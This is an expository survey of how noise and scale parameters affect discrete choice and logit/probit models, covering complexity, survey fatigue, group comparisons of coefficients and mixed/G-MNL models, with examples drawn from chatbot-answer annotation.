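Swait and Adamowicz fitted the model to ten datasets with between 567 and 13,955 choices each. Four recorded real behaviour, such as buying yogurt and travelling to work in São Paulo, and six came from surveys on subjects such as orange juice, moose hunting and camp sites. In eight of the ten, λ varied significantly with entropy. Four of these showed the predicted hump, while in the other four noise fell steadily as entropy rose. One of the two datasets without a significant effect was on canoeing sites. Its choice sets all had entropy between 1.04 and 1.32, which left little variation for estimating an effect.

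The size of the effect varied widely. For the 2,826 São Paulo commuters, the estimates imply that λ falls from 1 at zero entropy to 0.53 at an entropy of 0.91, which nearly doubles the standard deviation of the noise. As entropy rises further, λ increases and reaches 1 again at an entropy of about 1.8. In the largest survey, one of two on camp sites, λ never falls below 0.97 and reaches only about 1.2 for six equally attractive sites. That effect is statistically significant, but it would hardly change anyone's choice probabilities.

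Swait and Adamowicz suggest that noise may fall steadily because people try harder as choices become more difficult, or because those datasets contained too few easy choices to show the rising part of the hump. Occasional slips could also produce this pattern, because a constant rate of slips makes easy questions look noisier than hard ones. If people who would otherwise pick the better option 99.9% of the time click at random on 5% of questions, however easy, they pick it 97.4% of the time. The log-odds drop from 6.9 to 3.6, as if λ had nearly halved. On a closer pair, the same slips lower the rate from 73% to 72%, and λ seems to fall by only 6%.

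The model also assumes that everyone has the same tastes. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that differences in taste may explain part of the effect they attribute to complexity. They also point out that in their model, a price increase can affect choices not only in the usual way, by making a product less attractive, but also by changing how close the products are in value, which changes λ. A model with constant λ may therefore overestimate or underestimate how strongly people respond to price.

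Surveys need easy questions as well as hard ones. Close choices are informative because they force people to make trade-offs, but researchers can't measure how noise changes with closeness if every choice is close. For the orange juice survey, Swait and Adamowicz recommend including choice sets with entropy from 0.75 to 1.25 instead of only from 1.00 to 1.25.

### The number of options, attributes and levels

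Entropy depends only on the total value of each option, so it can be the same for two similar laptops as for a cheap, slow laptop and an expensive, fast one that are equally good overall. The second pair seems harder to judge, because the buyer has to weigh a large saving against a large loss of speed. Dellaert, Brazell and Louviere (1999), in *The Effect of Attribute Variation on Consumer Choice Consistency*, tested this idea with prices. They predicted that larger differences between attributes would make people less consistent even if the average difference in utility stayed the same. In their choice experiments, people did choose less consistently when prices differed more, and also when prices were higher overall.

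DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, studied how the complexity of choice sets affects consistency. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, systematically varied five features of a survey about routes: the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels, and the number of questions. All five affected λ, but none had a systematic effect on willingness to pay, as we would expect if the format changed only the noise.

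Hensher (2004), in *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality on Willingness to Pay*, found otherwise among car commuters in Sydney. Those with more information to process placed a higher average value on saving travel time. λ cancels out of willingness to pay, so more noise alone can't explain the difference. Caussade and colleagues used Hensher's survey instrument in Chile, but their model let the format change λ, while Hensher's let it change the taste weights. The results may differ because of the respondents or the models.

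### Noise in rankings and long surveys

Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, examined whether people's choices become noisier within a single exercise. About 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine options by arranging cards along a metre stick, once each for bus services, bus stops and vehicles. Bradley and Daly turned each ranking into eight successive choices and estimated a separate λ for each rank, with λ for the top choice set to 1.

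| Choice | Services | Stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The noise in the eighth choice, which orders the two worst options, seems to have at least four times the standard deviation of the noise in the first. To check whether their method could create this pattern by itself, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with equal noise at every rank, and the estimates of λ stayed close to 1. But the simulated commuters all had the same tastes, so the check can't rule out that differences in taste between real commuters produced part of the decline in λ.

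When Bradley and Daly let taste weights as well as λ differ by rank, the models fitted significantly better in all three experiments. Commuters may order the worst options by different criteria from the best ones, in which case the lower values of λ partly reflect a change in taste. Letting λ vary by rank also changed the estimated preferences. With a constant λ, avoiding a change of bus was worth 0.59 times as much as avoiding a 20% fare increase. When λ varied, it was worth 1.07 times as much. Bradley and Daly advise using only the top three or four ranks and allowing for differences in λ between them.

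Their second case study became the standard evidence for fatigue. In a survey for the Dutch railways, 243 travellers chose between pairs of train services, about 13 pairs each on average. The first pair was a warm-up in which one train was clearly better. With λ set to 1 for the second and third choices, it was 0.76 for the fourth and fifth, 0.57 for the tenth and eleventh, and 0.33 for the twelfth and thirteenth. A traveller who picked the better train 90% of the time in the second and third pairs would pick it about 67% of the time by the twelfth.

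The steepest drop came after the tenth choice, when the sample had changed. The software stopped presenting choices once it could infer a traveller's full ranking of the nine trains, which took between 10 and 16 choices. Everyone made the first ten choices, but only travellers whose ranking was still incomplete made the later ones. These travellers may have differed from the rest from the start, so the decline up to the tenth choice is better evidence of fatigue than the drop after it.

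Bradley and Daly also conclude that fatigue changed only the noise. They say that giving each position its own taste weights did not significantly improve the fit. But they report a gain of 33 log-likelihood units for 45 extra parameters, which is significant at the 5% level in a likelihood-ratio test (twice the gain is 66, the threshold is 61.7, and p is about 0.02). The test treats repeated answers from one person as independent, which may overstate the evidence, so it is unclear whether tastes changed. Any change had little effect on the value of time, which was between 11.2 and 11.6 guilders an hour whether or not λ varied.

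### Learning, and the case against fatigue

Respondents may also become more consistent as they answer more questions. The first few questions are unfamiliar, and respondents may still be working out what the attributes mean or how much they care about them. If so, λ would rise during the survey, at least until boredom or tiredness set in.

In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) argued that researchers had relied too heavily on the Dutch railway result, which came from a study Daly had co-authored. Their review found conflicting evidence. Holmes and Boyle found more consistent choices in the last of four tasks than in the first. Brouwer and colleagues found that λ rose over five tasks, and respondents' ratings of their own certainty supported this. Other studies found learning followed by fatigue, with the turning point after six tasks in one, nine in Caussade and colleagues' survey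 and ten in another. But Phillips and colleagues found noisier choices in the second half of a 12-task survey, and Savage and Waldman found that answers deteriorated online but not by mail.

Hess and colleagues then analysed five surveys from the United States, the UK, Denmark and Australia, with nine samples and about 7,200 respondents. Each respondent answered up to 8, 15 or 16 questions about travel. None of the samples showed a steady decline in λ. The ratio of λ on the last question to λ on the first was 1.00, 1.17 and 1.23 in three samples of drivers in Atlanta, 1.61 in a British survey about rail safety and 1.34 among Sydney commuters. Many of these increases were too imprecise to distinguish from no change, so they are stronger evidence against severe fatigue than for learning. Models that allowed tastes to differ between people also showed no consistent decline.

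The railway survey may have been unusually tiring. It repeated the same nine trains in different pairs, and Hess and colleagues suggest that this may have bored people. The later surveys make it hard to defend a general rule that choices deteriorate after ten questions, though they don't show that people can answer any number without tiring. Ignoring the changes in λ also made almost no difference to willingness to pay. In the first Atlanta sample, for example, an hour of travel time was worth $11.45 with a constant λ and $11.44 when λ varied by question.

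### Separating the effects of order, learning and fatigue

If everyone answers the same questions in the same order, we can't distinguish fatigue from question difficulty. A low λ on question 12 may mean that people were tired by then, or that the question had an unusually hard trade-off. The order can also distort taste weights, for example if the expensive options all come late, when people choose more carelessly.

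Randomising the order solves this problem. Each question then appears about equally often in each position, so differences in λ between positions don't reflect differences in the questions. Hess and colleagues used only surveys with randomised order, and suspect that many earlier studies of fatigue did not randomise it. Bradley and Daly also presented pairs in random order, which may be why allowing for fatigue hardly changed their estimates of the value of time.

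Even with a random order, λ at each position reflects both learning and fatigue. If the two cancel out, λ stays flat, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither occurred. A rise followed by a fall suggests learning first and fatigue later, but some fatigue could also be present during a steady rise. To separate the two effects, a researcher can randomly give some people practice questions and others a break before the later questions. The practice should reduce learning during the survey, and the break should reduce fatigue.

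Repeated questions provide another check. Suppose a survey asks one question in positions 2 and 4 and a similar question in positions 14 and 16, and randomises which of the two comes early. If people repeat their answers more often in the late pair than in the early one, they have become more consistent. If the share of people choosing each option also shifts, their tastes may have changed. People may remember their earlier answer, so the repeats shouldn't be too close together.

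Researchers can also randomly assign surveys of different lengths. Hess and colleagues report that Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen gave people 5, 9, 13 or 17 questions. Compared with the group given 5 questions, the group given 17 made slightly noisier choices, but the group given 9 made less noisy ones.

A company that pays people to compare chatbot answers can use the same methods. In a heteroscedastic logit of the comparisons, z could include the length of the two answers, the number of comparisons the annotator has made that day and the time since the last break. If the annotation platform groups pairs by topic, it should randomise the order of the groups, or the estimates will mix the effects of fatigue and topic difficulty. The travel surveys are a poor guide to how quickly annotators tire, because their respondents made no more than 16 choices, while an annotator may make hundreds and may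 have to read long technical answers instead of short lists of fares and travel times.

### When a change in taste looks like noise

When questions are hard or come late in a survey, people may start to ignore some attributes or adopt a simple rule, such as always picking the cheapest option. Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, note that psychologists and marketing researchers had long reported that people use different strategies for different decisions. Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*, describe earlier work by Hess and Rose arguing that respondents who are still learning also tend to consider only some of the attributes.

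A model in which only λ can vary will treat such a change as noise. Suppose Ana judges chatbot answers on accuracy and clarity. At the start of a session, an advantage in either adds 2 to the log-odds that she picks an answer. By the end, she no longer checks accuracy, but clarity still adds 2. In some pairs, one answer is better on both criteria, and in others, one answer is clearer while the other is more accurate.

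| Pair | Ana's choice early | Ana's choice late | Late prediction if only λ varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer better on both | 98% pick it | 88% pick it | 88% pick it |
| One clearer, the other more accurate | 50% pick the clearer | 88% pick the clearer | 50% pick the clearer |

If an analyst uses the early choices to fix the taste weights, the best-fitting late λ is exactly half the early one. The analyst would conclude that Ana's noise had doubled, although she responds to clarity as consistently as before. The second row shows that this conclusion is wrong, because noise can't turn an even split into a strong preference. If the company used this λ to correct her late choices, it would treat them as noisy evidence about accuracy when they contain no evidence about it.

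The remedy is to fit a model in which both λ and the taste weights can vary, and compare it with one in which only λ can. This extends the two-dataset test to T survey positions. With K coefficients, separate estimates for each position use TK parameters. The model with common tastes and a varying λ uses K + T − 1, so the test has (T − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. In long sessions, it is simpler to give each attribute its own γ, so that its coefficient is w_k e^(γ_k z). Only λ varies if all the γ_k are equal, and the test of that restriction has K − 1 degrees of freedom. In Ana's case, γ would be near zero for clarity and strongly negative for accuracy.

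Hess and colleagues ran the first version of this test on their surveys. The table shows eight of their nine samples, with degrees of freedom from the formula above.

| Sample | Questions | Taste statistic | 5% threshold (degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, first sample | 8 | 33.2 | 41.3 (28) |
| Atlanta, second sample | 8 | 64.4 | 41.3 (28) |
| Atlanta, third sample | 8 | 59.4 | 41.3 (28) |
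| British rail safety | 15 | 99.4 | 90.5 (70) |
| Danish commuters | 8 | 55.2 | 23.7 (14) |
| Danish non-commuters | 8 | 153.6 | 23.7 (14) |
| Sydney commuters | 16 | 81.9 | 113.1 (90) |
| Sydney non-commuters | 16 | 111.2 | 113.1 (90) |

In five of the eight samples, a change in noise alone can't explain how choices varied during the survey. Hess and colleagues also report significant results for both Sydney samples, but they used 34 degrees of freedom instead of 90. Sixteen separate models with seven coefficients each have 112 parameters, and the model where only λ varies has 22. With 90 degrees of freedom, neither Sydney result is significant at the 5% level, although the one for non-commuters comes close. Hess and colleagues also caution that these tests don't account for each person answering several questions, so the narrowly significant result for the British survey is less secure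 than the Danish ones.

λ can be misleading on its own. Among the Danish non-commuters, it fell by 65% between the first and second questions, a drop that could be mistaken for sudden, severe fatigue. In the first question, many respondents picked the option on the left, which made their choices easy to predict and the fitted λ high. From the second question on, λ fell because they relied much less on position, probably because they had started to compare the options properly. A separate constant for the left-hand option in each question would have shown the change in reliance on position directly.

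As when comparing two datasets, a non-significant result may only reflect low power, because splitting a survey by position leaves few choices in each part. The test also cannot distinguish a respondent whose concern for every attribute gradually falls by the same proportion from one whose choices are getting noisier.

Asking people about the task can help explain a change in λ. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* used respondents' ratings of how difficult they found each choice, instead of assuming that complicated questions felt hard. Ratings can show that a question with low entropy was confusing, or that a complicated one was easy because the respondent used a simple rule. They can't measure noise directly, because people may also find a choice difficult when they understand both options perfectly and like them equally.

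## Comparing logit and probit coefficients between groups

Researchers often compare groups on yes/no outcomes, such as whether a person voted, won a promotion or marked an answer as harmful. They usually fit a logit or probit model and ask whether some influence matters more in one group than in another. They either fit each group separately and compare the coefficients, or fit everyone together and add an interaction term, the product of the influence and a 0/1 variable for the group. With either method, a difference in noise between the groups can look like a difference in the influence's effect.

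### How unequal noise creates an interaction

Suppose every assistant professor has a propensity for promotion, which is a weighted sum of recorded qualifications x plus a random term, and wins promotion when it passes a threshold. The weights a are the same for men and women, but the random term varies more among women. Let G be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let 1 + δ be the men's noise standard deviation divided by the women's, which is also the women's relative scale. Allison shows that the log-odds of promotion are then

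(a₀ + a₁G + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + …)(1 + δG).

Multiplying this out gives each qualification its usual term, such as a₂x₂, plus an interaction, δa₂Gx₂. If δ is −0.26, every qualification appears to count 26% less for women, although committees give it the same weight for women and men.

Linear regression escapes this, because extra noise makes its slopes less precise but doesn't shrink them.

Hoetker (2004), in *Confounded Coefficients*, simulated how often the usual comparison goes wrong. In one simulation, both groups had the same true effects, and Hoetker generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations at each level of noise. The usual test found a false difference in 22% of the datasets when the standard deviation of one group's noise was 1.2 times the other's, in 68% when it was 1.4 times, and in 92% when it was 1.6 times. In another simulation, one variable had a 25% larger true effect in the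 second group, but that group had three times the noise. The interaction term was significant in the right direction in 4 of 1,000 datasets and in the wrong direction in 94.

### Erratic behaviour and unmeasured causes

Sociologists call the variance of the noise "residual variance". It reflects both erratic behaviour and unmeasured causes. A committee might decide differently on the same file next week, or it might respond predictably to grants, teaching or a career break that don't appear in the data. Allison suspected unmeasured causes, because women scientists of the period had more varied careers than men.

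Researchers can reduce the unexplained variation from unmeasured causes by measuring them, but this doesn't reduce the variation from erratic behaviour. In a logit, it therefore helps to record anything that affects the outcome, even if it is unrelated to the influence being studied. Allison reports that in larger models of the same promotions, men's coefficients were no longer systematically larger than women's, which suggests that much of the gap came from what the smaller model left out. Among annotators, a similar omitted cause would be something that one group consistently rewards but nobody recorded, such as a polite tone.

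### Allison's test on the promotion data

Allison's data cover 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors in the United States, with one record for each person in each year, or 2,797 records in all. Separate logits gave these coefficients:

| | Men | Women | Women ÷ men | Chi-square for difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in post | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 | 2.24 |
| Years in post, squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 0.67 | 2.74 |
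| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.26 | 2.90 |
| Number of articles | 0.0737 | 0.0340 | 0.46 | 5.37 |
| Prestige of department | −0.431 | −0.371 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

Only the coefficient on articles differs significantly between men and women at the 5% level (a test statistic above 3.84). On the usual reading, an extra article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%. But every other coefficient is also smaller in size for women, as we'd expect if women's outcomes were noisier.

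Allison's test is the counterpart of Swait and Louviere's procedure for choice experiments:

1. Fit men and women separately and add the log-likelihoods. This gives −832.73 with 12 parameters.
2. Fit them together with the same slopes but separate intercepts. This gives −838.53 with 7 parameters.
3. Add δ to the joint model. This gives −836.28 with 8 parameters, and δ is −0.26.
4. Compare steps 2 and 3 to test for equal noise. The statistic is 4.50 with 1 degree of freedom (p = 0.03).
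5. Compare steps 1 and 3 to test for equal slopes. The statistic is 7.10 with 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.13).
6. To test a single slope, let it differ between the groups in the model from step 3. For articles, the log-likelihood rises to −835.13, and the statistic is 2.30 with 1 degree of freedom (p = 0.13).

Allison concluded that unequal noise could readily explain the difference in the coefficients for articles. An estimate of −0.26 for δ means that women's noise had about 1.35 times the standard deviation of men's. With common slopes, the model implies coefficients for articles of 0.064 for men and 0.047 for women, each within about one standard error of the estimate from fitting that group separately. So the data are compatible with equal treatment of articles but don't establish it. Allison also warned against drawing substantive conclusions from such a reduced set of variables.

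In Hoetker's simulations, the test of equal slopes had the right error rate, finding false differences in about 5% of datasets at every level of noise. When one group's noise was 1.4 times the other's, the test detected a 10% difference in one effect in 22% of datasets and a 20% difference in 62%. (Hoetker's text gives 46 detections in 1,000 for the 10% difference, but the accompanying table shows 223. The 46 belongs to the row with no difference.)

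The test of equal noise performed worse. It missed a 1.4-fold difference in noise in nearly half the datasets, although a difference that size makes the usual comparison wrong in 68% of datasets. Allison had suggested returning to the usual comparison when the noise test was not significant. Hoetker reports that after seeing these results, Allison said they called that advice into question.

### The assumption that some effect is equal

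A test of one particular slope needs at least one other slope to be equal in both groups, because that slope supplies the relative scale. Suppose we use the separate coefficients and assume that just one of the other influences had the same true effect on men and women:

| Influence with the same true effect | Women's relative scale | Effect of an article for women ÷ men |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige of department | 0.86 | 0.54 |
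| Years in post (first term) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.26 | 1.81 |

Depending on the choice, an article was worth about half as much to a woman as to a man, or nearly twice as much. All three versions fit the data equally well, since each only rescales the women's coefficients. The last version is very imprecise, because the women's coefficient for selectivity is smaller than its standard error.

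The choice of assumption can matter in large samples too. Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, analysed diabetes among 16,226 older Americans and tested whether the coefficient for being female differed between white and nonwhite respondents. The p-value was 0.16 when they assumed that income had the same effect in both groups, 0.12 when they assumed this for obesity, and 0.01 when they assumed it for age and physical activity. They had no substantive reason to prefer any of these assumptions.

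Hoetker suggests comparing ratios of coefficients instead, since noise cancels out of them. The ratio of the articles coefficient to the prestige coefficient is 0.54 times as large for women as for men. This is the same number as in the first row of the table, but it needs no assumption about prestige because it now describes how much articles mattered relative to prestige. Comparing ratios requires plenty of data. Hoetker's test of equal ratios gave false positives in 4% of datasets with 1,000 observations and in 33% of datasets with 100, so a difference it detects in a small sample is weak evidence of a real one.

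### Williams's case against routine use

Allison recommended using the method routinely. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argued that this could do more harm than ignoring the problem. Williams simulated two groups of 500 with equal noise but different effects. In the first group, x₁ and x₂ both had an effect of 1. In the second, x₂ had an effect of 2, and the effect of x₁ varied.

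| Effect of x₁ in second group | Test wrongly finds unequal noise | Test correctly finds unequal effects | Estimated difference in effect of x₂ (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 99.9% | 3.35 |
| 1.0 | 92% | 91% | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 36% | 0.36 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 5% | 0.01 |
| 3.0 | 100% | 60% | −0.33 |

The noise test fails in every row because it assumes the effects are equal in both groups, so any real difference in them is counted as part of δ. The last column comes from a model that assumes only that x₁ has the same effect in both groups, and it is accurate only in the row where that is true. When both effects are larger in the second group, as might happen if men gained more than women from both education and experience, this model understates the difference or reverses it.

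Some of these mistakes come from the order of the tests. A researcher who first tested whether the effects were equal, as Swait and Louviere do, would nearly always have rejected equality in the first two rows and had no reason to interpret δ. But no order of tests helps when both effects double, because doubling them produces exactly the same choices as halving the noise.

The order in which we add the parameters also matters for the biochemists. If we add δ first, it is significant (4.50), and a separate articles coefficient for women then adds little (2.30). If we add the separate articles coefficient first, it is significant (5.57, using the log-likelihood in Williams's 2024 teaching handout), and δ then adds little (1.22). With the same number of parameters, a model in which only articles count differently for women fits slightly better than one in which only the noise differs. Allison's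 sequence therefore favoured noise over unequal treatment without strong evidence for either.

The handout also applies a model that Hauser and Andrew developed to study how family background affects progress through school. Their model allows all effects to be weaker by the same proportion at one stage than at another. When fitted to the biochemist data, it gives the same slopes and log-likelihood as Allison's model, and the effects are again 26% smaller for women. Allison would interpret this as women having noisier careers, while under Hauser and Andrew's approach it would mean that every qualification counts for less for women. Because the two models fit equally well, we can't use the data to choose between these interpretations.

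### Heterogeneous choice models

Williams recommends a broader family, heterogeneous choice models, in which

P(yes) = F(β′x / exp(γ′z)).

F is the logistic or normal cumulative distribution. The numerator describes what makes a yes more likely, and the denominator describes what makes outcomes noisier. The denominator has the same exponential form that researchers use to study fatigue and complexity, and here a positive γ means more noise. Allison's model is the special case in which z contains only the group. Its γ for the biochemists is 0.302, which gives the same ratio as before, e^0.302 = 1.35.

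Because z can include several variables, Williams used a stepwise procedure to choose them for the biochemists. It chose only the number of articles, not gender. Williams suggests that almost no one with few articles was promoted, while results varied more among those with many. Stepwise selection can pick up chance patterns, so this result is only suggestive.

The handout gives a simpler explanation. When Williams added the square of the number of articles to an ordinary logit, the log-likelihood rose from −835.75 to −823.31, a much bigger improvement than from adding either δ or the gender interaction. The interaction between gender and articles shrank from −0.0375 (p = 0.02) to −0.0045 (p = 0.81). Each additional article seems to have helped less than the one before. The number of articles also varied more among women (a standard deviation of 7.4, against 6.0 for men), so a straight line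 fitted to the women's records would probably be flatter. On this reading, neither unequal noise nor unequal treatment is needed to explain the smaller coefficient for women, which is a reason to try curved effects before fitting a model of the noise.

Heterogeneous choice models can also mislead. Williams describes work by Keele and Park, who re-analysed a study of attitudes to abortion that used a probit with unequal noise. When they calculated the standard errors by resampling, only 13 of the study's 22 significant coefficients remained significant. Their simulations showed that leaving a relevant variable out of the model's noise equation could bias the estimates more than ignoring unequal noise altogether.

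### Outcomes with more than two categories

Ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", provide more information about noise than yes/no answers. The model assumes that people have an underlying attitude and that thresholds divide it into the available answers. If two groups use the same thresholds, the distances between thresholds provide a common unit for measuring each group's spread. A group whose answers concentrate at both extremes has a wider spread than one whose answers cluster in the middle, and the analyst can estimate that difference without assuming that any slope is equal across the groups. A yes/no question has only one threshold, so it provides no such distance.

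Williams applied this to American surveys from 1977 and 1989, which asked whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her child as a mother who doesn't work. Letting the spread differ by year and sex improved the fit significantly (chi-squared of 29.3 with 2 degrees of freedom). An ordinary ordered logit estimated that strong agreement rose by 7.4 percentage points and strong disagreement fell by 5.0. When the spread could vary, the estimates were about 4 and 7.9, so most of the change came from fewer people strongly disagreeing.

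The comparison works only if both groups interpret the answers the same way. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) compared countries on a single question about happiness. The results for India could mean that the question distinguishes less well between happy and unhappy people there, or that Indians vary more in how they answer. The results for Indonesia could mean that Indonesians are happier, or that they tend to choose higher answers. The same doubts apply to annotators who score chatbot responses from 1 to 5.

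### Comparing probabilities instead of coefficients

Probabilities depend only on the ratio of effects to noise, which can be estimated from the data. Long (2009), in *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities*, therefore compares the groups' predicted probabilities at chosen values of the other variables. In a model where the number of articles is the only other variable, male biochemists with 15 articles had a 23% chance of promotion in a given year, and women with the same number had a 14% chance. This 9-point gap is significant (z = 4.11). The gap is 1.6 points and not significant at 7 articles, and about 45 points at 40 articles.

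This method requires no assumption about which effects are equal, but Long acknowledges that it can't show whether a gap comes from effects, noise or both. The predictions also depend on the shape of the model. The 45-point gap is calculated on the assumption that each article adds the same amount to the log-odds, which the squared term in Williams's handout contradicts. Few scientists in the data had 40 articles.

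Researchers can compare a variable's effect between groups using its marginal effect, the change in probability when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. Equal coefficients don't imply equal marginal effects. In an example from Long and Mustillo, one group's probability rises from 20% to 40% and another's from 1.0% to 2.6%. Both odds ratios are about 2.65, but the probability rises by 20 percentage points in one group and less than 2 in the other.

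Analysts can calculate marginal effects for people with specified characteristics, or average them over each group's members. The average also depends on who is in the group. If diabetes becomes more common with age until about 75 and less common after that, ageing will have a larger average effect in a younger group even if both groups follow the same curve. In Long and Mustillo's data, the average effect of being five years older differed significantly by race (p = 0.002), but the effect for people with average characteristics did not (p = 0.17).

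### When the yes/no outcome is the question

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that unequal noise is not a problem for most researchers who worry about it. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate from 20% to 60% in one group and from 50% to 80% in another. The odds ratios are 6 and 4. If the researcher is interested in success itself, the treatment had a larger effect in the first group by this measure, regardless of any unobserved propensity.

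The same goes for unmeasured causes. In another of their examples, the odds ratio is 2.00 among both men and women, but 1.86 when the two groups are combined. All three odds ratios are correct, and each describes a different population.

Their argument depends on what the researcher wants to know. A training course might leave people's average propensity to find work unchanged but double the noise around it. Someone whose log-odds of finding work were −2 would then have log-odds of −1, so their chance would rise from 12% to 27%. If the aim is employment, the course would have helped. A researcher who read its positive coefficient as a rise in average propensity would be mistaken, and could make the same mistake with only one group.

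Kuha and Mills examined 84 articles with yes/no outcomes that cited the literature on this problem. None explicitly distinguished the outcome from an underlying variable. Such a variable, for example trust or pain, was arguably of interest in only 17% of the articles, and in most of those the researchers had measured it on a finer scale and then reduced it to two categories.

But Kuha and Mills say that the underlying variable does matter in economic choice models, because it is the difference in utility. Their objection therefore does not help anyone who wants to know whether one group of raters cares more than another. For such questions they recommend measuring the underlying variable with at least three indicators, at least two of which work the same way in both groups.

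### Choosing a method

A company that wants to know how often two groups of annotators will flag an answer can compare probabilities. To find out whether one group cares less about safety, it needs a method that estimates the underlying preference, and it has to accept that method's assumptions.

| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a yes in each group, for people with the same recorded characteristics? | Predicted probabilities (Long) | Can't separate effects from noise |
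| How much does an influence change the chance of a yes? | Marginal effects (Long and Mustillo) | Averages also depend on who is in each group |
| Does one influence matter more relative to another? | Ratios of coefficients (Hoetker) | Unreliable in small samples |
| Could unequal noise alone explain all the differences in slopes? | Allison's test of equal slopes | Can't detect effects that differ by a common factor |
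| Does one influence have a different effect on the underlying propensity or utility? | Allison's test of a single slope | Needs another effect to be equal, so report the result under several choices |
| What makes answers more or less variable? | Heterogeneous choice model (Williams), preferably with ordered answers | Needs the right variables in the noise part and, for ordered answers, shared thresholds |
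| Do groups differ in an underlying attitude? | Several indicators (Kuha and Mills) | At least two indicators must work the same way in both groups |

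## Separating noise from taste when every individual differs

The methods for comparing groups, datasets and survey positions need a recorded variable that divides the choices, but often no recorded variable shows which raters are noisy. An annotation project may have thousands of raters who each judge a dozen pairs, and any of them could be careless. Each rater n then has their own taste weights w_n and scale parameter λ_n, and their choices depend on these only through the product θ_n = λ_n w_n.

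Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Cleo, judge chatbot answers on accuracy and clarity. Ana's coefficients are 2 and 1, Ben's are 1 and 0.5, and Cleo's are 1 and 2. Cleo's tastes must differ from Ana's, because Cleo weights clarity more than accuracy and Ana does the reverse. Ben's coefficients are half Ana's, so he may be noisier or may care less about both qualities. Since the late 1990s, researchers have disagreed about how much of the variation between people resembles the difference between Ana and Ben, and whether a model can show that this kind of variation comes from noise.

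### Three models of variation between people

A dozen choices are usually too few to estimate one person's coefficients well, so analysts estimate how the coefficients vary across everybody. In a mixed logit,

θ_n = w + η_n,

where w is the average coefficient for each attribute and η_n is person n's deviation from it. Most analysts assume that the deviations follow a normal distribution. The probability of a person's T choices is

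P_n = ∫ P(choice 1 | θ) × … × P(choice T | θ) f(θ) dθ,

which averages ordinary logit probabilities over f, the distribution of the coefficients. Fitting the model means finding the averages, spreads and correlations that make the observed choices most likely. Many analysts set the correlations to zero.

The scale-only model, or S-MNL, gives everyone the same taste weights and lets only the noise vary:

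θ_n = λ_n w, with ln λ_n = −τ²/2 + τz_n.

Here z_n is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the term −τ²/2 keeps the average λ at 1. A larger τ means that people differ more in scale.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, combined the two as the generalized multinomial logit, or G-MNL:

θ_n = λ_n w + γη_n + (1 − γ)λ_n η_n.

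The model reduces to a mixed logit if λ_n is 1 for everyone, and to the scale-only model if every η_n is zero. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much a person's deviations grow with their λ. When γ is 0, the formula becomes λ_n(w + η_n), so λ_n multiplies the whole coefficient, as a scale parameter should. When γ is above 0, λ_n doesn't multiply part of each coefficient, and Hess and Rose point out that it is then not a scale parameter in the usual sense.

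The models differ greatly in how many parameters they use to describe how people vary. With ten attributes, a mixed logit with correlated coefficients needs 55, while the scale-only model needs one. All of the models need several choices per person. Fiebig and colleagues warn that with only one choice each, very different parameter values fit almost equally well.

### The case for a scale term

Jordan Louviere, who devised the two-dataset test with Swait, argued in a series of papers that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale. An early example is Louviere and Eagle's *Confound it! That pesky little scale constant messes up our convenient assumptions* (2006). Part of the evidence came from models fitted to one person at a time. The coefficients didn't look normally distributed, and one person's coefficients often looked like a multiple of another's.

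*Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, by Louviere, Street and colleagues, explains how to fit such models. They asked people for the best and worst options in each set, then for the best of the rest, which gave a full ranking and so more information per person. They then fitted a separate logit to each of the 560 people, who chose among pizzas or among fruit juices. Fitting each person separately doesn't require an assumption about how tastes vary across people, which can bias the results if it is wrong.

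But each person's coefficients are still products of scale and taste, and their sizes also depend on how Louviere and colleagues turned rankings into choices. They counted how often each option would win if the person chose consistently from every subset of the options. For four options, the counts are 8, 4, 2 and 1. An imaginary traveller who always ranks flights by fare therefore gets coefficients 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) apart for successive fares. An ordinary logit would make those coefficients infinitely large. The 0.69 comes from the counting rule, so the method is better for comparing people's trade-offs than for finding out who is noisy.

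Fiebig, Louviere and colleagues tested the idea on ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They compared the models using criteria that reward a high log-likelihood and penalize extra parameters. By the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the best model always included a scale term. It was G-MNL in seven surveys and the scale-only model in three. By the Akaike criterion, which has a smaller penalty, an ordinary mixed logit was slightly better in the two charge-card surveys.

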